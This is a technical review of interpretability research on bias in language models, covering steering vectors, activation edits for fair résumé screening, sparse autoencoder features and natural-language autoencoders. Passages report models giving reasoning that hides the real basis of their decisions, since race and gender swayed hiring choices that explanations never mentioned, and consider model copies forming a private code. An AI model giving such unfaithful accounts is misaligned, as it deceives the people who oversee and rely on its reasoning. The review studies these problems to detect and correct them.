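All three stereotype vectors had negative cosine similarity with the refusal vector in the middle and later layers. Lu and Panickssery find this intuitive, because giving a biased answer is the opposite of refusing to answer. But adding a stereotype vector partly subtracts refusal, so it should have made the model refuse less.

One possible explanation, based on the distinction between recognising harm and refusing, is that a feature for unacceptable content would enter the refusal and stereotype vectors with opposite signs. The refusal vector points towards the acceptable answer in its pairs, which is a refusal, and away from the one that complies with a harmful request. The stereotype vector points towards the unacceptable answer in its pairs.

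Suppose the first coordinate measures unacceptable content and the second measures declining to answer. The stereotype vector might be (2, 0) and the refusal vector (−1, 3), which gives a cosine of about −0.3. If later layers produce a refusal whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 1.5, adding either vector to (0, 0) triggers a refusal, since both sums are 2. The stereotype vector does this by raising the first coordinate, as if the model were about to write something offensive.

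If this explanation is correct, adding a stereotype vector should lower the refusal reading at the layer where researchers add it but raise the reading in later layers.

However, these refusals may need less explanation than they seem to. The unsteered model already refused the race and religion prompts, so the stereotype vectors caused new refusals on only two prompts. Lu and Panickssery also don't report testing random vectors of equal length, so any strong disturbance might have had the same effect. Seven prompts, judged by reading the answers, are too few to show how often the effect occurs.

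### Does reducing one bias reduce others?

The idea of a common bias representation predates this experiment. Zou and colleagues computed a vector from StereoSet's race examples alone and subtracted it from the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The model then stopped making the gendered assumption that "she" referred to a nurse. They infer that the vector corresponds to "a more unified representation of bias".

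They also asked the model to describe patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease.

| | Descriptions of women | Descriptions of Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 97% | 60% |
| Race vector subtracted | 55% | 13% |

The second column would have fallen to about 34% if steering had changed only the balance between women and men. It fell further, so steering also affected how often the model described the women as Black. But the model may have mentioned race less often, and these figures can't show whether it did.

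This is better evidence of transfer than the single completions from Llama 2 7B, but the calculation above applies here too. Subtracting (2, 0, 1) removes as much of the shared component as subtracting (2, 1, 0). If that component makes the model write offensive or careless answers, a race vector will reduce gender bias even in a model that represents the two separately. Transfer therefore shows only that two vectors share some component that affects behaviour.

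The shared part could be a preference for cautious answers. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed eight vectors in Mistral 7B for biases such as age, disability and nationality. They used BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. In one question, the police stop a car with David Li and Timothy Schneider in it, and the model must say who was driving. The model answered "David Li" without steering and "Can't answer" with steering. The second answer is correct because the text doesn't say who was driving.

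Steering raised accuracy on BBQ by 12.8 percentage points on average. But "can't answer" is the right choice in half of BBQ's questions, so a vector that merely made the model choose this option more often could raise the score considerably, whatever kind of bias it came from. The gain on StereoSet, which has no such option, was only about 1 point, and the religion vector lowered the score there. Siddique and colleagues report one accuracy for each kind of bias. Separate figures for questions with and without a definite answer would help show whether the vectors had this effect. They leave interactions between vectors to future work.

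In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of biases in Llama and Qwen models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Besides social stereotypes, they included errors of judgement, sensitivity to how information is presented, and a preference for the first option in a list. For social bias, they compared prompts saying that demographic information often helps to understand people with prompts saying that such information doesn't reliably predict anything about them. This contrast comes closer to a disposition than StereoSet does, because it varies whether the model should rely on group membership. However, the instruction's wording also varies, and the vector may encode that difference too.

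Steering reduced bias scores by 26% to 32%. Weak steering in the middle layers worked for social stereotypes and the preference for first options, but the other two families of bias needed strong steering in early layers. This difference is evidence against a single feature for all biased reasoning, though it may also reflect the different datasets used for each family.

Huang and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.01 between the two models' bias vectors, yet steering reduced bias at similar rates in both. They take this as a sign of shared functional organisation. The cosine is little evidence of whether the models organise bias differently. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so their vectors could be perpendicular even if they organised bias in exactly the same way.

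### Vectors for gender itself

A "gender bias vector" can also mean a vector for gender, the demographic attribute that cancels in StereoSet pairs. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) extracted such vectors without labelled examples. They asked eight chat models to name the gender in a sentence and calculated a disparity score:

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

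They sorted the sentences into female, male and neutral by this score. Then they subtracted the average neutral activation from the activation of each female and male sentence and averaged the results for each gender, giving more weight to sentences with larger scores. The vector is the difference between the two averages after scaling each to length 1. The researchers still have to supply lists of female and male words, but the model's scores determine how each sentence is classified.

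The projection onto this vector correlated with the disparity score at 0.85 to 0.98, depending on the model, compared with 0.69 to 0.96 for an ordinary difference in means. Removing the vector's component from the activations reduced the typical size of the disparity from 0.49–0.65 to 0.02–0.37.

Cyberey and colleagues call this a reduction in gender bias, but their score also counts correct answers as bias. About half of the dataset kept its explicitly gendered words. When a sentence mentions a woman and the model correctly answers "female", the disparity is large. The result therefore mainly shows that their vector captures gender.

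In a second task, which is more informative about stereotypes, the researchers asked a small Qwen model what people with various first names do for a living. The projections followed the gender associated with each name, though the prompts had no other gendered words. The researchers then adjusted the gender component's zero point to suit the new task and removed the component. This narrowed the gap between feminine and masculine names for most of the job titles with the largest gaps, including "nurse" and "software engineer". The association between names and jobs therefore seems to depend partly on the gender attribute. A StereoSet vector could affect the same answers through a different mechanism, since each of its pairs keeps the group fixed.

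### What safety training does to race

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what safety training changes by comparing Llama 3 models before and after it, using explicit and implicit prompts. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter version.

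| Measure | Unbiased score | Base model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with statements linking "black" to negative words | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Safety training made the model reject stereotypes when asked about them, but made the biased pairings more common. If training had turned down a single bias feature, the model should have agreed with stereotypes less and produced fewer biased pairings.

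Sun and colleagues propose that the safety-trained model represents "black" and "white" as colours rather than races when the prompt is ambiguous. To test this in the 8-billion-parameter models, they copied the activations of these words into a question about whether a hidden word refers to race or colour. The safety-trained model favoured colour, while the base model was almost evenly split. When the activations came from names that suggest a person's race, the safety-trained model strongly favoured race.

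They then replaced the activations of the two words with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the effect was largest in early layers. Finetuning the model to read the words as referring to race reduced the figure to 42.4%. Making race more prominent thus reduced bias, whereas some hiring experiments try to reduce bias by removing race. In the terms used above, the model has to represent the attribute before it can recognise the stereotype.

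Part of the 91.4% may reflect unpleasant associations with the colour black, since Sun and colleagues count any pairing that a reader could plausibly take as racial. The results still show that safety training can change when a model represents an attribute, which a cosine between two stereotype vectors wouldn't reveal. They don't show whether training brings race and gender closer together, because Sun and colleagues studied only race.

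### Political vectors

Political bias raises the same question of whether one vector represents one concept. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, a trained classifier distinguished Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945, while the difference in means reached only 0.715. Tam interprets the gap as evidence that partisanship needs more than one dimension. But the classifier also uses a single direction, so the gap may only show that the difference in means isn't the best direction for separating the two groups.

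Pushing activations along the classifier's direction changed the model's position on some issues. When asked to complete "Medicare for All would", the model praised universal coverage if steered left and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" if steered right. It also invented quotations from real politicians. However, it opposed repealing Obamacare when steered in either direction. Removing the direction made a description of Bernie Sanders neutral, but an answer about Medicare for All remained conservative.

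The direction that separates Democrats from Republicans probably combines many narrower features. Tam used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into parts, and five of the ten most predictive parts matched recognisable partisan themes, such as voting rights or criticism of the administration. Democrats and Republicans tweet about different subjects, so the direction encodes those subjects. A "unified" bias vector could likewise be a sum of several narrower ones.

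Two other projects tested political steering more widely. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) uses a separate classifier direction for each ideological axis in a DeepSeek and a Mistral model. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven models and 14 languages, and reports that steering shifted answers to the Political Compass Test questionnaire in multiple languages. This is evidence that the vectors don't depend on particular words. But, as in the experiments on risk-taking, a change in questionnaire answers doesn't necessarily mean a change in behaviour.

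### How to test whether safety training merges biases

To be decisive, a repeat of the Llama 2 experiment would need equal numbers of checked examples for each kind of bias, with every question used twice and the answers swapped the second time. It would also need a vector for unacceptable answers that have nothing to do with social groups, such as dangerous medical advice. Researchers could remove this vector's direction from the gender, race and religion vectors and study what remains. The two accounts predict different results for a comparison of the base and chat models.

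| Measurement | If training merges kinds of bias | If training adds a shared "unacceptable" component |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the parts specific to gender, race and religion | Shorter in the chat model | About the same in both models |
| Cosines after removing the "unacceptable" direction | Still higher in the chat model | Similar in both models |
| Steering with only the specific parts | Little effect in the chat model | Each part mainly affects its own kind of bias |

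To measure noise, researchers would compute each vector twice, from separate halves of the examples. For the steering test, they would test every vector on every kind of bias, using hundreds of prompts and random vectors for comparison. They would need to count refusals separately from unbiased answers, because otherwise a model that refuses every question about race would appear unbiased. They would also need several pairs of base and chat models, since the cosine of 0.8 comes from only one pair.

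## Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Adding a stereotype vector shows what researchers can push a model to write, but not whether the model uses race or gender in decisions about people. Karvonen and Marks tested this for hiring by neutralising both attributes in models that screened résumés. Their experiment concerns the demographic attribute and its effect on decisions, out of the four meanings of "bias representation".

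### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks tested language models on 111 real information technology résumés. They changed only the name and pronouns, so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or White man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In simple prompts, the warnings kept the gap between interview rates for Black and White candidates to about 2 percentage points at most.

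The researchers then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but a gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This last test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The largest gaps were about 12 points. The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, even with all language about diversity deleted from Meta's description.

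The models' written reasoning did not reveal any of this. The researchers checked more than 1,000 responses and found none that gave race or gender as a factor, according to *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a post about the study published on the forum LessWrong. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signals changed. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" for the stated reason that skills from government work were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", whose résumé was otherwise identical, and gave that government background as part of the reason.

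Readers of the post pointed out that the prompts included almost no information about the job, and the researchers agreed that this was a fair criticism. One reader suggested that models may expect a screening system at a company like Meta to favour these groups. The researchers found this plausible, but could not explain why demanding only top candidates also widened the gap.

Other audits suggest that the gap often, but not always, runs in this direction in current models. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models with post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten such models compared with their base versions,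 post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large. It also made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, so much of the increase comes from models responding more strongly to everything in a profile.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models favoured White candidates by 2.1 points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.6 points in 2024, and that the race gap had disappeared by 2026. Correcting bias by adding a vector requires knowing which group the model favours and by how much. The affine edit doesn't require this information, because it moves every candidate to the same position.

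### The affine edit, step by step

Karvonen and Marks derived their directions from a synthetic dataset of short scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions. They made four calculations for each attribute at each layer.

1. They averaged the activations over all token positions, separately for the two groups. For race, this gives r₊ for one group and r₋ for the other.
2. They subtracted the averages and divided each coordinate i of the result by its standard deviation σᵢ, which measures how much that coordinate normally varies: dᵢ = (r₊ᵢ − r₋ᵢ) / (σᵢ + ε). The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. They then scaled d to length 1, which gives the direction u = d/‖d‖.
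3. They projected both averages onto u and took the midpoint: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved each activation h to that midpoint: h′ = h − (h·u − b)u.

Suppose that activations had only one coordinate, with averages of 10 and 4 for the two groups and a standard deviation of 3.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled difference | (10 − 4) / 3 | 2, which becomes u = 1 |
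| Midpoint | (10 + 4) / 2 | 7 |
| Shift for a candidate at 9 | 9 − (9 − 7) | 7 |
| Shift for a candidate at 5 | 5 − (5 − 7) | 7 |

Both candidates end up at 7, so later layers can't use this coordinate to distinguish them. Karvonen and Marks applied the shifts for race and gender together, at every token position and in every layer.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes no difference in one dimension, but with more coordinates it changes the direction. If the averages differ by (4, 6) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the scaled difference is (4, 3) and u is (0.8, 0.6). The second coordinate counts for less because it varies more. Karvonen and Marks found that this scaling helped preserve general knowledge in the Gemma-3 models.

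### Results and costs

In all four open models, the edit reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points, and typically to less than 1, including in the test where a college was the only signal of race. The historically Black colleges in that test (Howard and Morehouse) and the predominantly White ones (Georgetown and Emory) were in the same two cities and had broadly similar standing.

The table shows the costs. MMLU is the test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are for realistic prompts.

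| Model | MMLU before and after | Interview rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

In simple prompts, where the models were already nearly unbiased, the edit changed interview rates by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in realistic prompts primarily to the correction of bias, but this is unlikely to explain all of the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate. Even if race and gender each caused a gap of 12 points, moving every group to a common rate within the original range would change the average by at most 12 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient for some other reason.

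Plain ablation, which sets the component to zero, worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral in early trials but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect this is because Gemma-3's activations are exceptionally large. For example, if the two groups' averages were 402 and 398, the affine edit would move a typical activation by about 2, while ablation would move it by about 400. Zero can also be a poor reference point when editing refusal.

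### What removal adds to the evidence

Unlike experiments that steer towards bias, this one shows that a bias already present in a model's decisions depended on what the edit removed. Karvonen and Marks don't report a comparison with edits along random directions. But the edit can't have closed the gap just by breaking the models, because they still accepted some candidates and rejected others, and their decisions in simple prompts hardly changed.

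The directions also carried over from short synthetic scenarios to real résumés, and from groups signaled by names to groups signaled by colleges, so they are not tied to one prompt format. The edit worked where warnings in the prompt failed, but the researchers did not compare it with finetuning. They doubt that finetuning on the same synthetic data would help, because the models already treat the groups equally on that data.

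A name can suggest social class or age as well as race, so the edit may have neutralised several attributes together. That possibility weakens the claim that researchers have found the model's representation of race, though it may not matter to a company that wants equal interview rates.

The edit may also leave traces of race. In the example with two coordinates, the group averages differ by (4, 6) before the edit and by (−1.44, 1.92) after it, because the scaled direction no longer points from one average to the other. A linear classifier could still use this remaining difference. Nonlinear traces can survive even if the averages match. If one group's activations were always −1 or 1 and the other's always 0, both averages could be 0, but a later layer could still distinguish the groups. The small remaining gaps suggest that the models made little use of such traces in these tests, though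 they might in others.

Equal interview rates also don't show that a model judges candidates equally. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed an expertise vector from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites. They gave 111 résumés from the same source to two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3 8B. Subtracting the vector lowered the hiring rate from 78% to 53% in Gemma-2 9B and from 95% to 41% in Llama.

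Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender, but projections onto the expertise vector did. Perhaps the models represented one group as more expert and another influence cancelled the advantage. If so, an edit that removed only the other influence would create a gap in hiring rates. But the differences in projection may have been too small to matter, or the models may not have relied on them. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the projection did not decide those cases. Measuring expertise projections before and after the affine edit would help to show whether the edit equalises how the models represent expertise as well as hiring rates.

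### A race subspace that transfers poorly

An earlier attempt to remove race from decisions had weaker results. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave small Gemma and Llama models invented profiles of university and job applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White.

The researchers used distributed alignment search instead of computing a difference in means. This method learns a subspace, or set of directions, that represents an attribute. It takes the part of the model's activation for one applicant that lies in the subspace and copies it into the activation for another applicant. It adjusts the subspace until the model makes the decision it would make if the second applicant had the first one's name. In Gemma, the subspace that worked best had 500 dimensions, about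 a quarter of the activation's total.

To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over all races. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the decision across the four races for each set of qualifications, averaged over all profiles. It is 0 if race never changes a decision and can't exceed 50. In Gemma, the method reduced the score from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions (58%) and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring (38%). In Llama, it reduced the score by 32% for admissions but did not work for hiring.

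The results differ from Karvonen and Marks's partly because the measures differ. Before the edit, Gemma hired 69.5% of White applicants and 62.0% of Black applicants. Afterwards, it hired 66.0% and 67.5%. The difference between group rates, which is the measure Karvonen and Marks use, shrank from 7.5 points to 1.5, a reduction of 80%. The bias score fell less because it counts every decision that changes with race, including changes in opposite directions that cancel out in the group rates. A score of 5.3 means that the decision still varied for 11% to 12% of profiles, though individual names may explain some of this. Similar changes could also be cancelling out in the gaps of under 1 point that Karvonen and Marks report.

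A more serious weakness was that the edit did not transfer reliably between prompts. A subspace trained on admissions reduced bias in hiring, but when the researchers rewrote the admissions profiles as bulleted lists, the edit cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the profiles stated race explicitly, the edit lowered the bias score, but averaging the entire activation lowered it about as much, so the race subspace contributed little. With these explicit profiles, Gemma accepted only 19% of White applicants and 71% of Latino ones, although it had favoured White applicants when only names signalled race.

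The reason Karvonen and Marks got better transfer is unclear. They used larger models and shifted activations along one direction per attribute at every position and layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at the last token of one layer. A large subspace trained on one template can easily include features of that template. Editing it can also do more damage. Removing the subspace entirely made Gemma reject every applicant, which gives a perfect bias score of 0.

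### Average gaps and gaps within occupations

The same problem arises when a study averages over occupations. In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested models that can process images by showing them a picture of a man and a woman with the same occupation and asking, for example, which one was the doctor. For each occupation o, let Δ(o) be the share of answers that follow the gender stereotype minus the share that go against it. The stereotype gap is the average of Δ(o) over all examples, so positive and negative values can cancel. Per-occupation bias is the average of |Δ(o)|, which measures the size of the imbalance regardless of direction.

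Steering can improve the first measure while worsening the second. In this invented example, steering lowers Δ by 10 points for every occupation.

| | Doctor | Nurse | Teacher | Pilot | Stereotype gap | Per-occupation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After | 30 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 15 |

The gap disappears only because steering introduces a bias against the stereotype in three occupations that previously had none. Adding the same vector to every input could easily have this effect.

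The next table shows what happened when Monteiro Paes and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition (CAA) to five models. The last column gives the result of their own method, Direct Steering Optimization (DSO), at full strength.

| Model | Stereotype gap: before, CAA | Per-occupation bias: before, CAA | Per-occupation bias: DSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7%, 15.9% | 32.7%, 31.1% | 15.9% |
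| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.0%, 22.4% | 25.8%, 28.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.6%, 17.3% | 26.9%, 28.2% | 10.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.3%, 8.2% | 26.5%, 30.9% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.9%, 29.2% | 30.2%, 37.2% | 23.4% |

CAA narrowed the stereotype gap in three models but increased per-occupation bias in four, though the increase in Gemma-3-4B is within the margin of error. In Gemma-3-12B, it more than halved the gap while increasing bias for the typical occupation. But CAA lowered both measures in three text-only models tested on identifying whom a pronoun referred to.

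DSO uses reinforcement learning to find its adjustments. For each occupation, it penalises whichever kind of answer the model currently gives more often, so it can't succeed by offsetting a bias in one occupation with the opposite bias in another. At full strength, however, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on pictures with a clear answer from 96.5% to 80.0%. A weaker setting kept accuracy at 95.7% and still reduced per-occupation bias to 15.4%.

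The affine edit is less likely to overcorrect in this way because it moves all candidates to a common point rather than pushing them all in one direction. But Karvonen and Marks used only information technology résumés, so their results can't show whether the edit works equally well across occupations.

### Steering learned features

Another way to reduce bias is to steer with directions from a sparse autoencoder, called features, which don't require contrast pairs. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias or politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on the model's general knowledge, but stronger steering damaged it badly.

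Many effects were hard to predict from the features' labels. Turning up a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Turning up an anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9 points. Anthropic points out that a feature's label describes the texts in which it is active, which doesn't guarantee that turning it up will have a matching effect.

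The most promising features were one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, which lowered BBQ bias scores for all nine kinds of bias. But a model can also lower its score by answering less often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, show that on questions without enough information to answer, BBQ's score is

bias score = share of questions answered × stereotype preference among those answers

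One experiment removed a stereotype direction from Qwen2.5-7B and measured the score and the share of questions answered. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| Kind of bias | Bias score | Share answered | Preference among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 98% → 65% | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 85% → 49% | 0.09 → 0.15 |

For age, the model became less stereotyped and also answered less. For religion, its answers became more stereotyped, but the score didn't show this because the model gave fewer answers. Answering less explained more than half of the change in only 17% of the 99 settings that Li and colleagues analysed, so it is usually not the main cause. But a neutrality feature seems especially likely to make a model answer less. Anthropic reports stable accuracy for the multiple-perspectives feature, but the model could still be answering less. "Can't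 answer" is correct for only half of BBQ's questions, so choosing it more often can raise accuracy on those questions and lower it on the rest, leaving the total about the same.

Later results on feature steering are also mixed. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that turning up a feature in Phi-3 Mini made the model refuse safe prompts more often and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. Jørgensen and Hansen got better steering results by choosing features differently, but they still regard the method as controlled damage to a model, which makes it less useful in production.

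The closest later test of racial bias comes from medicine. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for features in two Gemma-2 models that predicted whether a hospital patient was Black. The most predictive one responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When they turned it up, the share of patients whom the models considered at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. As in the hiring experiments, the models' explanations never mentioned race.

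Removing the feature helped in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, removal lowered the share who were Black from 88% to 46%. Prompting the model to avoid stereotypes lowered it to 64%. In more realistic tasks, such as assessing risks from patients' notes, removal did not reliably reduce bias. The belligerence result is also hard to interpret. Ahsan and Wallace attribute it to race, but the feature responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so it may also represent a history of violence.

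## Cross-checking vectors with other tools

Researchers usually name a steering vector after the examples they used to build it, so a vector built from corrigible answers is called a "corrigibility vector" even if much of it encodes the word "Yes". Other interpretability tools can test whether the name is accurate because they analyze the vector without relying on those examples.

### Splitting a vector into learned features

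A sparse autoencoder seems well suited to this, since people can often label the features into which it splits an activation. One common design computes the strength of every feature in its dictionary as

z = TopK(ReLU(W(h − b)))

Here h is the activation and b is a learned centre. Multiplying by W measures how strongly the centred activation matches each feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. The autoencoder rebuilds the activation by summing the features' directions, weighted by z, and adding b back.

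This works for activations but can fail for the difference between two activations. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for each of two coordinates, and the centre is (10, 10).

| Input | After subtracting the centre | Feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Activation with the behaviour, (12, 10) | (2, 0) | 2 and 0 |
| Activation without it, (10, 13) | (0, 3) | 0 and 3 |
| Difference vector, (2, −3) | (−8, −13) | 0 and 0 |
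| Difference vector times 10, (20, −30) | (10, −40) | 10 and 0 |

The behaviour raises the first feature by 2 and lowers the second by 3, but encoding the difference vector directly shows neither change. The centre cancelled when the researcher subtracted one activation from the other, so when the encoder subtracts it, the vector moves far from anything the autoencoder was trained on. Multiplying the vector by 10 makes the first feature appear without changing the vector's direction. The second never appears, because ReLU removes negative values. The encoder can also find features that neither activation has. If the dictionary included a feature for the direction (−1, 0), the difference vector would activate it at a strength of 8.

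A better method is to encode the two activations separately and subtract their feature strengths, which gives the correct answer of 2 and −3. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) allowed negative values in another way, by training a linear probe on the feature strengths and adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its probe weight. Fewer than 1% of the 16,384 features accounted for half of each vector's squared length. But Yap didn't examine which texts activate those features, so the breakdown shows how concentrated the vectors are but not what they represent.

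### Nearly perpendicular vectors, similar effects

Yap built these vectors for five traits of AI agents in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (here, willingness to take risks) and deference to the user. In each of 50 tasks, the model could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help.

The largest cosine similarity between any two of the five vectors was 0.086, yet all five made the model less likely to ask the user. The table shows their effects in standard deviations at a steering coefficient of 2.

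| Vector added | Completing a task without asking the user | Number of other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +1.00 |
| Tool use | +0.68 | +0.62 |
| Deference | +0.52 | +0.75 |
| Persistence | +1.29 | +0.25 |
| Risk calibration | +1.29 | +0.26 |

Even the deference vector, which should have made the model ask more often, made it ask less. Yap concludes that the five vectors mainly change one disposition, whether to act independently or defer to the user.

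The evidence for this is weak for persistence and risk calibration. Yap counts a task as autonomous if the model never asks the user a question, even if it does nothing else. These two vectors mostly stopped the model from asking questions without making it do much more on its own. The model made no tool calls in 70% of tasks with the risk calibration vector, compared with 38% without steering. The other three vectors increased independent action, though of different kinds. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector, applied more strongly, 88% were web searches. Yap doesn't report a comparison with random vectors, so disturbing the model in any direction might have caused some of the drop in questions.

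The cosines are also hard to interpret, as Yap acknowledges, because the vectors come from different layers, between 15 and 23. Only the tool-use and risk calibration vectors share a layer, and their cosine was −0.065. The probes for these two traits were almost equally accurate, but only the tool-use vector made the model do more. Yap calls the risk calibration direction causally inert, which is too strong because the vector changed how often the model asked for help. The probe may be at fault, and Yap didn't rule this out by trying a difference in means.

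Despite these problems, the results weaken arguments that two vectors act separately because their cosine is low. Cheng and colleagues also found that refusal vectors with cosines as low as 0.10 worked through mostly the same connections. Hewitt found that vectors with a cosine of 1 can have different effects, because a single direction steered a model towards four different tasks at four lengths. So neither the cosine of 0.8 between the gender and race stereotype vectors in Llama 2 nor the lower cosine in the base model establishes whether the two vectors have the same effects. To find out, researchers would have to steer with each vector and measure both kinds of bias.

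### Single neurons as ready-made vectors

Each layer has thousands of neurons in the network that processes each position separately. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector that the model applies to itself in certain contexts. The work was published in November 2026 through Anthropic's fellows programme.

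Researchers chose neurons partly by reading the passages that activate them most and automated descriptions of those passages. They also used the J-lens, a tool that lists the words an internal vector makes the model more likely to produce. Choosing neurons this way requires no contrast pairs, so an imbalance in the pairs can't distort the result. In open models, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons' vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

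A description of when a neuron is active can miss what the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" when a prompt concerns either the Gospel writer or John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. An automated summary of the texts that activate this neuron omits the name. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled in the paper, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But two unrelated topics share the name "John", so a neuron can have one clear function without representing a single idea.

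Accounting for a whole activation is harder than interpreting one neuron. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A close match between a steering vector and one neuron would therefore support the vector's name, but it wouldn't show that the model relies mainly on that neuron.

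### Translating activations into sentences

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences instead of splitting it into features. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) and has used it in pre-release audits. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes an explanation of it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from the explanation alone.

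The two first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the texts behind the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. The measure of success is

1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

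Since the training rewards only reconstruction, the two copies could have developed a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so the information seems to come from the ordinary meaning of the words. The explanations also agreed well with sparse autoencoder features.

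The explanations contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this test was too noisy to check individual claims.

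Researchers can check a claim about a text against the text itself, but they can't check a claim about the model's computation this way. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that an explanation mentioning dogs could be true of the model's computation even when the text is a baking recipe, though this is unlikely. A difference in means is even harder to check because it doesn't come from any single text.

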